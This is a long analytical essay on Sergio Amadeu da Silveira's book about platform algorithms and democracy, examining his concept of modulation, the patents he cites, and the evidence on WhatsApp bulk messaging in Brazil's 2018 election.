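# Sergio Amadeu da Silveira's "Democracia e os códigos invisíveis" on algorithms and political choice

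## The book, its author and its three claims about democracy

*Democracia e os códigos invisíveis* is a short e-book on algorithms and politics by the Brazilian sociologist Sergio Amadeu da Silveira. Edições Sesc São Paulo published it in 2019 in Portuguese and English. Silveira argues that the software that selects and ranks what people see on services such as Facebook and YouTube can shape public opinion, and that citizens have no means of checking how. The "invisible codes" of the title are the algorithms.

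The English edition, Silveira's *Democracy and invisible codes* (2019), appeared on 27 August 2019 and runs to 120 pages. It is the fifth title in Digital Democracy, a digital-only series that Silveira edits. Gomes's *Democracy In The Digital World*, also in the series, is a history of the hope, dating from the 1970s, that information technology would improve democracy, whereas Silveira writes about what might go wrong. His chapters include one on democratic theory in the information society, one that pairs free speech with a "freedom of viewing", and one on whether algorithms can be useful to democracy. Sesc São Paulo (2017) said it wanted its digital-only list to consist of short, essay-like texts that people could read on a phone. The publisher's description of Silveira's book, which mentions "key authors and practical examples", fits that form. Such an essay can frame hypotheses well,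 but much of the evidence for them has to come from elsewhere.

Silveira is a professor at the Federal University of ABC, in greater São Paulo. His *Curriculum Vitae* (2010) lists a 2005 doctorate in political science from the University of São Paulo, with a thesis on collaborative mobilisation and property in intangible goods. He has long promoted a related cause, free software, meaning programs whose code anyone may read, change and share. From 2003 to 2005 he headed the National Institute of Information Technology (ITI), a federal body attached to the president's office, and sat on the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee, which brings together government, companies, academics and civil society on internet policy. He served on the committee again from 2017 until the end of May 2020, so he was still a member when the book came out, although its author note calls him a former one.

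This career helps to explain the book. Someone who believes people should be able to read the code they depend on will object to a secret ranking system before anyone has shown it does harm. Silveira also presented the argument publicly before the book came out. In November 2018 he told an audience that algorithmic operations were invisible, opaque and far from any social control (*Internet, democracia e eleições*, 2018). The following April he raised the question of how machine learning affects democracy with a committee of the Chamber of Deputies, in slides titled *O Estado democrático diante do aprendizado de máquina e demais sistemas algorítmicos* (2019).

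### From the data trade to politics

Two years before this book, Silveira published *Tudo sobre tod@s* ("Everything about every@ne"), on the trade in personal data. Meireles (2021) takes the phrase "economy of intrusion" from that earlier book to describe the commercial handling of personal information, and sets it beside the American scholar Shoshana Zuboff's better-known term "surveillance capitalism". In *Colonialismo tecnológico ou como podemos resistir ao novo eugenismo digital*, an e-mail interview with Silveira, Padilha and Facioli (2020) suggested to him that the two books form a sequence, the first on data markets and the second on how the information economy affects politics.

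Earlier in the interview, Silveira had told the business history of the data markets. After the dot-com crash of 2000, Google and Amazon turned to data. Google gave away its services and collected information about its users. Advertisers were competing for attention and wanted to reach ever narrower groups of likely buyers. In an article of the same period, Silveira wrote that it wastes money to advertise a car to someone who can't afford one or doesn't want one. Every further detail about a person therefore has a price.

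According to Silveira, political marketing follows commercial marketing. Parties hired specialists in television advertising when television spread, and they began to hire data scientists in the 2010s. Data scientists bring microtargeting, which means using data about people to choose small groups or individuals and send them different messages. Retailers buy databases, cross-reference them and build profiles of likely customers, and Silveira expected campaigns to do the same with every voter they could identify. He conceded that people may have exaggerated the importance of Cambridge Analytica, the British consultancy that obtained Facebook users' data for political work, but he thought the scandal mattered because it alerted democracies to the use of data in politics.

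It was safe to predict that campaigns would buy advertisers' tools, but success in selling goods is weak evidence that those tools can change votes. A shop learns within days whether an advertisement led to a sale, and can correct its profiles. Because the ballot is secret, a campaign can't check how each person voted, and it gets its result only once, on election day.

### Algorithms, platforms and opacity

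In *Algocracia S/A*, a law article that draws heavily on the book, Durão and Pinto (2021) report that Silveira defines an algorithm as a set of rules, linked logically and without ambiguity, for solving a problem (pp. 17–18 of the book). They say he derives the word from the Greek *arithmós*, number. The word is usually traced to the name of the ninth-century mathematician al-Khwarizmi, with the Greek affecting only the spelling.

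Long division is an algorithm in this sense. So is an instruction to show a user's posts newest first, and anyone can predict the result. The algorithms that concern Silveira are harder to predict. Silveira (2020), in *Discursos sobre regulação e governança algorítmica*, separates programs that follow rules written in advance from programs that change with the data they receive. The second kind spread in the 2010s. A feed that learns from data might rank posts by an estimate of how likely each user is to click on them, and revise it after every click. Two neighbours would then see different posts, and neither would know what the other saw.

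Platforms are the businesses that run such systems. *Responsabilidade algorítmica, personalidade eletrônica e democracia* (Silveira, 2020), an article submitted about two weeks after the English edition appeared, describes them as intermediaries between supply and demand that gather data on both, and gives Uber and YouTube as examples. The platforms relevant to this argument distribute material made mostly by their users. So much happens on them in real time that only algorithms can manage it. Silveira writes that the owners set the algorithms' goals but seldom decide how the algorithms reach them.

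He also stresses the owners' size. In slides from November 2018, he put the combined 2016 revenue of Apple, Amazon, Google and Facebook at 469.3 billion dollars, or 26 per cent of Brazil's gross domestic product (GDP). This comparison overstates the companies' relative size, because revenue counts all sales while GDP counts only the value added at each stage, but they are still very large by any measure.

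An algorithm is opaque when users, researchers and regulators cannot see how it decides. The causes are partly commercial and partly technical. Companies keep their algorithms secret. Silveira told Padilha and Facioli, "We do not know their algorithms," speaking of the social and entertainment platforms. Some algorithms are also harder to interpret than others. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of explicit tests, so its rules are visible. Silveira argues in the article on responsibility that with an artificial neural network, researchers can find out which units became active without learning what those units represent. A law could end the secrecy by ordering a company to publish its code, but a neural network's code might explain very little.

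### Three hypotheses

By Durão and Pinto's page references, Silveira sets out his hypotheses about algorithms and democratic societies from page 51 of the book. In the 2020 interview he restated them himself, in substance as follows:

1. Algorithms can distort the minimum conditions of equity between the political forces that compete for public opinion and votes.
2. They can modulate the formation of public opinion without this being transparent. Modulation is his word for steering people through control over what they see, read and hear, as opposed to persuading them with the content of a message.
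3. They act directly on privacy, through pervasive surveillance by devices.

Silveira uses *podem*, which covers both "can" and "may", in his claims about equity and modulation, but the plain present in his claim about privacy. It is fairly easy to establish that algorithms *can* distort a contest, since one demonstrated mechanism or one clear case is enough. Showing that they usually do, or that they did in a particular election, requires measurement.

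Silveira does not always keep to the weaker claim. He told Padilha and Facioli that YouTube's algorithm may have a bias, or even an instruction, that extends the reach of far-right videos, and that this *will* have enormous consequences for communication on the platform. A few sentences later he concluded that democracy cannot live with so much opacity and corporate power. The book's subtitle, "How algorithms are modulating behaviors and political choices", is also unconditional, and some readers have read the argument that way. De Marco, Lemes and Chiesse (2020), in *Algoritmos*, cite the book for the statement that algorithms change people and social spaces unnoticed and mould people's political choices.

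The precautionary principle offers a respectable reason to build a case on what "can" happen. Silveira appeals to this principle, familiar from environmental policy, in the article on responsibility. It allows a society to act against a danger that is possible but not fully proven. The conditional hypotheses may therefore be enough to justify regulation, but they do not establish what influenced anyone's vote.

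### Equity and the idea of democracy behind it

The equity hypothesis is the most politically important of the book's three, because it contains Silveira's view of what a democracy is. He told Padilha and Facioli that if the basic conditions of equity in the contest over opinion are profoundly distorted, "we cannot say that we have a democracy". He called this *the* hypothesis of the e-book before listing all three.

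The condition concerns procedure, not who ought to win or which policies are right. It resembles the theory of the American political scientist Robert Dahl, who held that democracy requires fair voting and also that citizens have alternative sources of information and a real chance to make their views known. The economist Joseph Schumpeter had a narrower theory, in which democracy is essentially a competition between leaders for the people's vote. A reader who agrees with Schumpeter could accept much of what Silveira says about platforms and still deny that democracy has ended. Silveira's conclusion requires the broader view, in which the fairness of an election depends partly on how people formed their opinions.

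Even on that view, the contest was never equal. Press barons backed candidates long before Facebook existed, and rich campaigns have always bought more advertising. The word "minimum" allows for some inequality, but Silveira does not say in the interview where the minimum lies. Equity also need not mean equal shares. Brazilian law, for example, divides free broadcasting time among parties mostly in proportion to their seats in the Chamber of Deputies. No comparable rule exists for a social media feed, and whether a feed seems fair depends on the standard used. A party might get more reach than it would in a chronological feed, but less than it would if every candidate had the same reach.

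A liberal objection goes further. Silveira himself reports, in the article on regulation, the legal scholar Eric Goldman's argument that search engine bias can benefit users by bringing them what they are looking for. If one party's posts reach more people only because more people want to read them, it is hard to say what the harm is. The most useful evidence for the equity hypothesis would therefore be a gap in reach between rival parties that remains after accounting for the audience's tastes. A change in reach when a platform alters its algorithm, while parties and voters stay the same, would also count.

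Durão and Pinto paraphrase it differently, attributing the damage to prediction and filtering. In their version, personalised content confines people to filter bubbles, where users mainly see what suits their existing tastes, and to echo chambers, where like-minded groups hear only themselves, and this upsets the balance between political forces. Silveira mentions neither bubbles nor echo chambers in his 2020 restatement. The book does seem to discuss bubbles, since Durão and Pinto cite page 78 for them, but that page comes well after the passage on the hypotheses, so they have probably combined the two discussions.

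A researcher studying bubbles should measure how varied each person's reading is, while one studying equity should compare rival parties' chances of reaching the public. If a platform shows left-wing users only left-wing posts and right-wing users only right-wing posts, but treats both sides alike, everyone is in a bubble and neither side has an advantage. If it gives every user the same varied feed but doubles one party's reach, there are no bubbles, but the contest is unfair. A study that found few filter bubbles would therefore count against Durão and Pinto's version of the hypothesis but barely affect Silveira's.

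### Privacy and modulation

The privacy hypothesis is the easiest to support as a description, because platforms funded by advertising routinely collect personal data and showing this doesn't require an experiment. According to Silveira, the technology itself makes this collection possible, since a network must precisely identify the sending and receiving devices to deliver a message. The same control that lets activists organise also lets others track them, so he calls the internet an ambivalent arrangement.

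The step from lost privacy to damaged democracy needs more argument. Durão and Pinto, who place the discussion of surveillance at page 60, fill the gap by citing the Brazilian economist Ladislau Dowbor and saying that business captures power through organised control of information. Lost privacy can also harm democracy more directly. A profile good enough to predict someone's vote undoes part of what the secret ballot protects, and people who know they are being watched may avoid certain pages or opinions. Researchers could examine the first danger by testing how accurately platforms can infer political views, and the second by studying what people stop reading or saying under surveillance.

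Surveillance also supplies the data for the other two effects. In the article on responsibility, Silveira writes that detailed knowledge of each profile makes it possible to *try* to modulate a person's needs and choices. The attempt may fail, so showing that a company holds the data does not prove that it can change a person's mind.

The remaining claim, the modulation hypothesis, is partly about causes and partly about knowledge. Any ranking changes what people see, but whether that changes what they think or how they vote is an open question. The best way to find out is to vary the feed for some users, leave it alone for others, and compare their opinions afterwards. The claim about knowledge is that those affected cannot tell. Silveira said in the interview that outsiders cannot assess precisely how platforms modulate behaviour. That is a fair complaint against the companies, but it also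 means that outsiders, including Silveira, cannot know how strong the effect is. In 2020 he also acknowledged, citing his own book, that modulation has no unambiguous definition.

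## How platforms are said to steer opinion: the concept of modulation and the patents

In *A noção de modulação e os sistemas algorítmicos*, Silveira (2019) explains at length the contrast between modulation and manipulation that the book makes on pages 56 and 57. The article first appeared as a book chapter in 2018, a year before *Democracia e os códigos invisíveis*.

### Manipulation and modulation

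Silveira uses "manipulation" to mean influence through messages. He traces the idea to early twentieth-century theories of mass communication, which held that a well-made message could hit the public like a "magic bullet" and implant an opinion. Later, the American researchers Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw argued in their agenda-setting theory that news coverage may not determine people's opinions but does influence which subjects they think about. Silveira groups these theories together because in all of them influence depends on producing the message.

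Users create most of the content on Facebook and YouTube, but Silveira argues that the companies still influence opinion because they decide how posts circulate. He rejects the view that any manipulation there is the users' own doing. To modulate opinion, a platform only has to find suitable material among its users' posts and direct it to particular groups. Suppose thousands of people post about a proposed tax, half of them in favour. A platform could affect the debate by showing undecided users mainly the hostile posts, without writing any itself. Users can join or leave the network, but only its owners can reprogram it. Silveira takes this idea of power from the sociologist Manuel Castells.

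Modulation therefore works by narrowing what a person sees. Platforms usually leave users some choice by offering more than one path, except, Silveira says, when modulation serves a paying client. The usual aim is to keep users comfortable and receptive to advertising. He accepts that people end up in bubbles but prefers to call them "samples", since platforms sort people into groups that advertisers want to buy. The word "bubble" suggests instead that these groups form around users' tastes.

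The contrast with older media is less sharp than Silveira makes it. Newspaper editors have always chosen among other people's reports, and agenda-setting theory is largely about the prominence they give to each subject. Platforms add a separate selection for every user. Readers of a newspaper all see the same front page, and a rival paper can criticise it, whereas only the platform can see everyone's feed.

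Salviano and Vicentin (2022), in *Modulação além do controle*, object that content and distribution are not fully separate. A message's content affects which users the algorithm shows it to, and broadcasters used to write for a general public because their medium reached everyone at once. A campaign that discovers which posts spread widely will write more like them, which makes it hard to tell how much of the effect is manipulation and how much is modulation.

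### Where the word comes from

Silveira notes that the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze took the term "modulation" from Gilbert Simondon's writings on technology, but he leaves aside the philosophical debate, which Salviano and Vicentin reconstruct. In a 1962 lecture, Simondon described modulation as a kind of amplification in which an input controls the flow of energy from a source without adding any energy itself. A tap controls water in much the same way. The comparison fits the platforms Silveira describes, which regulate the flow of messages that other people supply.

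Deleuze gave the word its political meaning about three decades later. Michel Foucault had described "disciplinary societies", which shape people in enclosed places such as prisons, schools and hospitals. Deleuze compared these places to moulds. He saw "control societies" replacing them, in which power operates continuously and beyond enclosed places, like a mould that keeps changing shape. He also wrote that the masses had become samples, data and markets, which is probably where Silveira found his alternative to "bubbles".

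### Freedom of viewing

In the article, Silveira defines modulation as control over the viewing of content, whether words, images or sounds. This helps explain why he called a chapter of the book "Freedom of speech and freedom of viewing". Freedom of speech traditionally protects a speaker from censorship, but someone can post freely on a platform and still reach almost nobody. In his November 2018 talk, Silveira asked how to guarantee free expression in the face of algorithmic power, and said that the platforms' learning algorithms determine what people should see and what they should not read.

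A right of speakers to be seen would be hard to defend, because attention is limited and every post that moves up a feed pushes another down. Viewers have a better case, since Article 19 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights protects the freedom to seek and receive information as well as to impart it. But nobody can look at everything, and even a chronological feed soon buries most posts. A workable freedom of viewing would therefore have to give viewers some choice over the rule that sorts posts, or at least knowledge of it. People who knew the rule might well choose the personalised feed.

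### Four steps from data to influence

Silveira divides modulation into four steps. A company identifies a person precisely, then builds a profile, often by combining several databases. Next it sets up constant tracking, which can cover clicks, links opened, time spent on each page and even deleted comments. Finally it acts on the person to steer their behaviour or opinion.

The steps would overlap, since tracking refines the profile and each attempt at influence produces new data. The first three steps only give a company knowledge. The argument about democracy depends on the fourth, which Silveira covers in one sentence.

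Silveira uses patents as evidence. He argues that the platforms' systems are closed and that the text of a patent, however generic, can help outsiders understand workings that users cannot see. His two most detailed examples come from the November 2018 talk and from the article, so they may not appear in the book.

### A stranger named Johnson

In the talk, Silveira quoted a passage about someone with fewer than five friends on a social network who goes to an event and searches for "Johnson". Two Johnsons are there, a friend and a stranger. The system would normally list the friend first, because the user is more likely to want that person, but it may put the stranger on top to encourage the user to meet new people.

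The passage comes from a Facebook patent, US 8,909,637, titled *Context-based ranking of search results* (Patterson, Johnson and Tseng, 2014). The patent describes a search tool for a social network. One inventor's surname may explain the example. Facebook applied for the patent in June 2011 and received it in December 2014. It later obtained a second patent with the same title (Patterson, Johnson and Tseng, 2017), so Silveira may have used either.

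The tool first ranks results by how well they are likely to suit the user. It treats people, places and events as points in a network and counts the links between them, so a direct friend outranks a friend of a friend. The ranking also depends on where the user is and what they have chosen there before. A separate operation then "boosts" certain results, which the inventors explain as artificially raising their rank. The less someone uses a feature of the site, the larger the boost for results connected with it. A person who doesn't know that the site offers games might search for "cafe" and find a game called Cafe Mystery near the top. The system could repeat such prompts until the person formed the habit. One factor Patterson and colleagues list is whether the social network wants to "train or guide the user toward certain search results or behaviors", a phrase Silveira also quoted.

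The example fits his concept of modulation well. Facebook adds no message and only changes the order in which two real Johnsons appear, for a reason that serves the company. Boosting appears in the patent's claims as well as its description. The claims define what the owner can stop others from doing, and the first covers boosting results "based on a business objective of the social-networking system".

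However, the objectives in the examples are modest: more friends, more games and more use of new features. Someone looking for a particular friend would still find the right name, one line lower. The same operation could raise one candidate's name above another's, and voters would be unlikely to notice, but this use is an inference from the design.

### Fright, with 74 per cent confidence

The article's main example is a Samsung patent, US9928462-B2. The published application, *Apparatus And Method For Determining User's Mental State* (Lee, 2014), describes a phone that infers its owner's mood from how they type. While the owner writes a message, the phone records typing speed, use of the backspace key, shaking, light and location. It sometimes prompts the owner to choose an emoticon and stores the answer with the readings. Once it has enough of these pairs, the software builds a model that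 can estimate the owner's mood without a prompt.

In Lee's example, the phone's owner types 23 characters a minute, presses backspace three times and uses special symbols five times. The phone shakes ten times, the light level is 150 lux, and a code shows that the phone is on a road. The model returns "fright" with 74 per cent confidence.

Silveira quotes these figures without discussing what the percentage means, and a reader could easily mistake it for a measured success rate. Lee reports no trial with users, and the percentage only illustrates what the model might output. In a working system, it would be the model's estimate of the probability that a particular guess was right. If such estimates were accurate, about one in four guesses made with that confidence would still be wrong. For example, a person typing slowly on a shaking phone beside a road may be frightened or just walking.

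Silveira says the patent could help with profiling and everyday tracking, the second and third of his steps, and it is well suited to both. It is less relevant to the fourth. The phone might respond to a mood by changing its colours, recommending music or a film, alerting a medical team, or telling a sad owner to cheer up. Recommending a film is a way of acting on someone's mood, which is very different from acting on their politics.

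Silveira used Google's patent search to show that Samsung was not alone. The search returned 5,162 patents and applications classed as similar, of which Facebook held 2.7 per cent, or about 140. Large companies were evidently working on related inventions, but Silveira does not explain what made a patent count as similar, so we can't tell from the total how many concerned emotions.

He then names five more patents and argues that their titles alone give an idea of their purpose. One, on choosing advertisements by personality and mood, sounds closer to his argument than Samsung's. A Yahoo patent shows the risk of relying on titles. Silveira's Portuguese translation describes a system for keeping "the user sensitive to context", which sounds like a way of influencing someone's mind. The English title in his bibliography is *System and method for maintaining context sensitive user groups*, and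 his translation omits the word "groups".

### From a patent to a changed opinion

Silveira acknowledges the main weakness of the patent evidence, which is that many patents go unused. He writes that companies register patents to apply them, but also to stop competitors from using an invention without paying. Some patents block a technology still under research, and others are held for use against rival firms.

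He has a fair reason for using patents anyway, since they are public and dated and come from the company itself. In exchange for protection, the applicant must describe the invention well enough for a specialist to reproduce it. But applicants write broadly, to cover uses they may never attempt. Patterson and colleagues write that the search tool "may" do one thing or another, and they introduce many examples with "without limitation".

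A company may describe a technique and never build it, or build it and never release it. If the company does release it, users may ignore the result, or they may respond, for example by accepting a friend request, without changing their opinions. Each of these steps needs its own evidence. Researchers could have tested whether Facebook used the Johnson boost by searching for the same names from accounts with few friends and accounts with many, but this test would not have shown whether the boost affected anyone's opinions.

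Patents give some support to a hypothesis about what algorithms *can* do, because they show that engineers had worked out a method and thought it worth protecting. They are poor evidence of how often companies use the method or how strongly it affects people.

Machado, a researcher at Silveira's university, used patents more systematically. In *A modulação algorítmica de comportamento e suas categorias operativas* (2020), she searched the US patent office's database for applications that Facebook filed from 2014 to 2017 and got 3,097 results. She screened the first 1,000 by title and abstract, kept 430 that concerned the Facebook social network itself, and judged 41 of those, just under a tenth, useful for modulating behaviour. This proportion is more informative than a single striking example because it gives some idea of what the other applications were for. However, the first 1,000 results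 may not represent the rest, and another researcher might have judged different applications useful.

Recommendation was a main feature of 27 of the 41 applications. One described a model of the user that predicts whether a message with certain content, sent at a certain time, will be "effective in eliciting a desired response", such as logging in or joining a group. Machado asks whether every recommendation system modulates behaviour. It seems so if modulation is control over what people view, as Silveira defines it, but that definition would also cover a feed sorted by date. Machado answers that the systems most useful for modulation are those that direct people to a specific action. This narrower idea is easier to test, since a researcher can check whether people take the action. It is also less connected to political opinion, since the action may be something like logging in more often.

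Claims based on patents can become exaggerated when others repeat them. IHU (2019), the website of an institute at a Jesuit university in southern Brazil, reported that Machado's study showed Facebook had the technology to know what people were feeling whenever they logged in, and could mould their emotions for its own benefit. A study of patents and patent applications cannot establish either claim.

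### A term that "explains" but is "hardly explained"

Salviano and Vicentin argue that Deleuze's idea of modulation has become an obligatory reference in social and political research on platforms, one that "explains" but is "hardly explained". The danger is that no observation could then count against it. If a user clicks on a recommended post, the analyst can call that modulation. If the user ignores it, the analyst can say the platform will use the refusal to modulate better next time.

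Their other objection is to the determinism in the bleakest reading of control societies, in which the system absorbs every deviation as new data and nobody can escape it. In that reading, elections go to whoever reaches the most users, and politics becomes stimulus and response. Salviano and Vicentin doubt that algorithms can prevent change so completely. They also point out that the magic bullet theory and algorithmic modulation share a somewhat behaviourist view of people, in which an outsider can predict and condition their responses. Silveira contrasts the two, but on this account modulation differs in its means of influence and may still assume the older theory's passive audience.

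Salviano and Vicentin take their alternative from Simondon, who treated modulation as only one way information spreads and grows. In another, which he called transduction, a change passes from neighbour to neighbour, as when a crystal grows in a solution or fire moves through a forest. A person can start the fire without deciding where it will go. Forwarded political messages spread in a similar way, because each recipient has to care enough to pass them on. In a third, organisation, the existing structure guides new changes, which in turn alter the structure. Salviano and Vicentin add that even modulation, as Simondon understood it, guides what people do without wholly determining it.

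They do not single out Silveira for this criticism, and they use his definition to separate modulation from manipulation. He partly explains the term by saying what platforms control and what data they need. But he does not explain how a reordered feed changes someone's opinion, and some of his sentences assume that it does. The first complaint applies to him when he writes that platforms attract so much money and attention because they manage to modulate perceptions and behaviour on a previously unimaginable scale.

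Silveira is less open to the charge of determinism. He concludes that modulation strengthens neoliberalism, which he describes as an attempt to reduce life to market competition, but that it also provokes resistance. Movements opposed to the system use the same networks, though they have not yet overcome it. His conclusion leaves room for organised opposition, but he says little there about ordinary users, who may scroll past a post, laugh at it or forward it to a friend as an example of nonsense.

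Silveira's hypotheses can also hold without determinism. A little over three percentage points separated the candidates in the runoff of Brazil's 2014 presidential election, so fewer than two voters in a hundred could have reversed the result by changing sides. In a contest that close, a platform could matter without completely controlling anyone. Salviano and Vicentin themselves quote Fernanda Bruno, Anna Bentes and Paulo Faltay's reminder that errors in these methods do not mean they have no effects. But this more modest claim depends on how many people a platform sways and in which direction.

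## Microtargeting and WhatsApp in Brazil's 2018 election, and what experiments have found since

Jair Bolsonaro, a far-right congressman, won Brazil's presidency on 28 October 2018, beating Fernando Haddad of the Workers' Party (PT) by about ten percentage points. Nine days later, Silveira discussed WhatsApp, Facebook's messaging service, in the same talk in which he discussed the Johnson patent. He summed up its use as private group communication, bulk senders, data mining, modulation and microtargeting. He said disinformation came mainly from groups and political forces "interested in hate speech".

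In 2020 he named those forces, telling Padilha and Facioli that the far right deliberately used disinformation to replace debate about facts with debate about belief. He said people who thought the whole political spectrum did this would respond to it badly. He said the most common technique was to take material out of context. For example, an influencer might hold up a book and describe something that isn't in it, and the cover would make the claim more believable because few viewers would read the book.

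The public record supports Silveira's claims about bulk messaging and, with some qualifications, about which side spread more falsehoods. It contains much less evidence about targeting and almost none about effects on votes.

### The trade in bulk messages

Ten days before the runoff, the newspaper *Folha de S.Paulo* reported that companies were buying bulk WhatsApp messages against the PT. The contracts were worth up to 12 million reais, according to O Popular's *Cassação de Bolsonaro e Mourão é rejeitada sob recados do TSE*. The law barred companies from donating to campaigns, so such payments would have been illegal regardless of the messages' content.

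In The Markup's *Brazil on the Brink of a Disinformation Disaster* (2022), the reporter Patrícia Campos Mello described the trade in mass WhatsApp messaging. Marketing agencies supplied software that imitated WhatsApp, and staff used it from dashboards to send thousands of messages to thousands of groups. She called it "very primitive". Clients could buy lists of voters with a particular profile, though some candidates, including Bolsonaro, already had their own. Most of the senders supported Bolsonaro, but she also found cases on the opposing side.

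Congresso em Foco's *Governador eleito do Distrito Federal foi beneficiado por disparos em massa* reports that *Folha* linked one tool, BulkService, to both presidential campaigns. Bulk sending was legal at the time if candidates used their own lists of numbers, the recipients had agreed, and the campaign declared the cost. IAPP's *WhatsApp utilized in mass messaging for political advertising in Brazil* summarises a BBC investigation, which found that campaigners for various parties had used software to scrape contact details from Facebook and then messaged those people in bulk.

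In *‘Leaflets’, memes, and chain messages*, Brito Cruz, Massaro and Borges (2019) of the research centre InternetLab asked voters to send in political messages they had received from unknown numbers. They got 78 responses, 11 of them about ordinary text messages. The material was linked to at least eleven parties, and some of it was as innocuous as a digital leaflet. The sample was too small and self-selected to show which party sent the most. They also cite a survey by the polling firm Opinion Box that gives a better idea of scale. In that survey, 26 per cent of Brazilians over 16 said they had received political messages from unknown numbers during the campaign.

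It is less clear whether anyone microtargeted these messages. In *WhatsApp and political instability in Brazil*, Evangelista and Bruno (2019) offer one hypothesis for Bolsonaro's success, that he benefited from a strategy of direct, targeted communication. The profiled lists fit that hypothesis, but sending one message to thousands of groups is nearly the opposite of writing a different one for each voter. To demonstrate microtargeting, a researcher would need both the lists and the messages to see whether different kinds of people received different appeals.

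### Inside the groups

For *Poder Computacional*, two researchers at ITS Rio, a technology institute in Rio de Janeiro, looked for signs of automation in 110 political WhatsApp groups that anyone could join through a public link. They collected 26,487 messages between 17 and 23 October 2018. The ten most active accounts sent 2,292 of these, or nearly 9 per cent. One account posted nine messages in ten seconds. Eight of the ten had impersonal photos and no personal name, and they mostly passed on media files with little or no text. The researchers concluded that these accounts were probably wholly or partly automated.

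That conclusion is plausible but uncertain. The busiest account sent 360 messages in the week, about 51 a day, which a devoted volunteer could manage. WhatsApp also lets users forward several files at once, so a burst of messages doesn't require a bot.

The evidence of coordination is firmer. ITS Rio found 223 pairs of groups with more than ten members in common, and in one case the same four administrators ran 17 other groups supporting one candidate. The researchers argued that the groups were a broadcasting network rather than isolated bubbles. They may still have formed one large bubble, since groups that back the same candidate can share members without hearing from the other side.

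ITS Rio warned against using its sample to compare candidates, because the sample depended on which groups had public links. The best-known comparison comes from The Guardian's *WhatsApp fake news during Brazil election ‘favoured Bolsonaro’*. In a sample of 11,957 viral messages from 296 groups, about 42 per cent of right-wing items contained information that fact-checkers had found false, against less than 3 per cent of left-wing items. This gap supports Silveira's view that disinformation was not evenly spread. However, public groups were not typical of WhatsApp. During the campaign the company said in *How WhatsApp Is Fighting Misinformation in Brazil* (Facebook, 2018) that more than 90 per cent of messages in Brazil went from one person to another and that most groups had about six members. Researchers could study the public groups because they were open, but nobody knows how far the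 same material travelled in family chats.

### What the company and the court established

Within a day of *Folha*'s report, WhatsApp sent "cease and desist" letters to companies that offered bulk messaging, according to Associated Press' *WhatsApp tells companies to stop spam amid Brazil elections* (2018). It later told an official inquiry that it had banned over 400,000 Brazilian accounts between 15 August and 28 October 2018, according to Engadget's *WhatsApp banned over 400,000 accounts during Brazil's election* (2019). Because encryption kept the company from reading messages, it identified these accounts by their behaviour, so the total may include many that were selling goods.

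In 2019 Ben Supple, who managed WhatsApp's election policy, acknowledged that firms had violated the company's terms during the campaign by sending bulk messages "to reach a large number of people". The Rio Times also quotes him as saying, "We know that elections can be won or lost on WhatsApp," but he gave no measurement to support this opinion.

The PT's coalition had meanwhile asked the Superior Electoral Court (TSE) to remove Bolsonaro and his vice-president from office. Luis Felipe Salomão, the judge who led the case, set out the evidence in *Ação de Investigação Judicial Eleitoral 0601968-80.2018.6.00.0000* (2021). WhatsApp had identified four firms that advertised bulk messaging and, in October 2018, had banned accounts linked to two of them. One of the four advertised three working shifts and up to 75,000 messages a day. At that rate, it would have taken more than four years to message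 each of WhatsApp's 120 million Brazilian users once, although recipients could forward the messages and other firms were also operating.

Salomão held that an organised network of supporters and people close to Bolsonaro had sent bulk messages for the winners' benefit. But he could not establish what the messages contained, how many people they reached or how voters responded. He also could not determine how far the candidates had taken part or whether companies had paid. WhatsApp told the court in November 2019 that it kept user records for six months at most, so the relevant ones were gone by then.

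On 28 October 2021 the TSE unanimously dismissed the case, but a majority ruled that bulk messaging with disinformation could count as an electoral abuse in future. The law required proof only that the circumstances were grave, not that the messages could have changed the result, and the evidence was insufficient. The ruling therefore does not establish whether the messages affected votes.

Wide reach did not guarantee votes in the 2018 election. ITS Rio points out that Geraldo Alckmin, a centre-right candidate, had almost half of the free television time in the first round but won less than 5 per cent of the vote. Separate evidence is therefore needed to show that an advantage on WhatsApp won votes. Research cited in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (2019) found that right-wing groups were more active than left-wing ones in spreading political content.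 This activity may have won votes for Bolsonaro, or his supporters may already have been more enthusiastic.

### A network without a ranked feed

WhatsApp is an awkward example for a book about algorithms because its chats had no ranked feed in 2018. Messages appeared in the order they arrived, and people saw them because someone had chosen to send them. *WhatsApp nas eleições de 2018* (Freitas, 2019) provides technical context. In a related study, Freitas and several colleagues followed 90 linked groups that supported six candidates, and more than 500,000 texts and images, over the five-month campaign. They attributed the messages' wide reach to connections between the groups. The spread of messages depended on people and the structure of their groups, rather than on a ranking algorithm like Facebook's.

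In Silveira's terms, much of the campaign was closer to manipulation than to modulation, since the senders chose the content and hoped it would persuade. The case supports his worries about money, data and bulk messaging, but gives no evidence that a platform's algorithm favoured one candidate. The campaign also had elements of modulation, because administrators who ran many groups controlled what their members saw, but these administrators were political activists, not the platform.

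WhatsApp was also opaque for a different reason than Facebook. Encryption hides its messages from the company itself, to protect the privacy that Silveira's third hypothesis is about. Freitas proposed a way to trace forwarded photos and videos. Each file is stored encrypted at an address on WhatsApp's servers and keeps that address when forwarded. The company could in theory use the address to find the first sender without giving the authorities general access to conversations. Freitas gave prosecutors leads on false material from 277 groups, but WhatsApp replied that it did not keep the upload records. He thought this might breach the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's 2014 internet law, which requires services to keep access records for six months.

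Silveira told Padilha and Facioli that the platforms are closed to independent audit, so "we cannot prove" that they favour hate speech or extreme positions. He thought it possible to prove that Bolsonaro's supporters produced disinformation on a mass scale. He said the claim that Cambridge Analytica won the 2016 election for Donald Trump still needed proof. He had no doubt that disinformation has some effect, but said of its size, "We are studying this."

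### An experiment on WhatsApp

*Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds*, by Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues, reports an experiment that tested part of this directly during Brazil's 2022 presidential campaign. The researchers asked one group of WhatsApp users to spend three weeks without viewing the images, videos and other media they received, and a comparison group to do the same for three days. Both groups could still read text. The researchers invited 1,135 people and enrolled 773, according to their slides, *Misinformation Exposure Beyond Traditional Feeds*.

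People in the three-week group recalled seeing fewer of the false rumours then in circulation. CSMaP's *Does reducing exposure to image and video content on messaging apps* reports a difference of 0.38 standard deviations, which would put the average member below about 65 per cent of the comparison group. But they were no better at telling true claims from false ones, and no less polarised.

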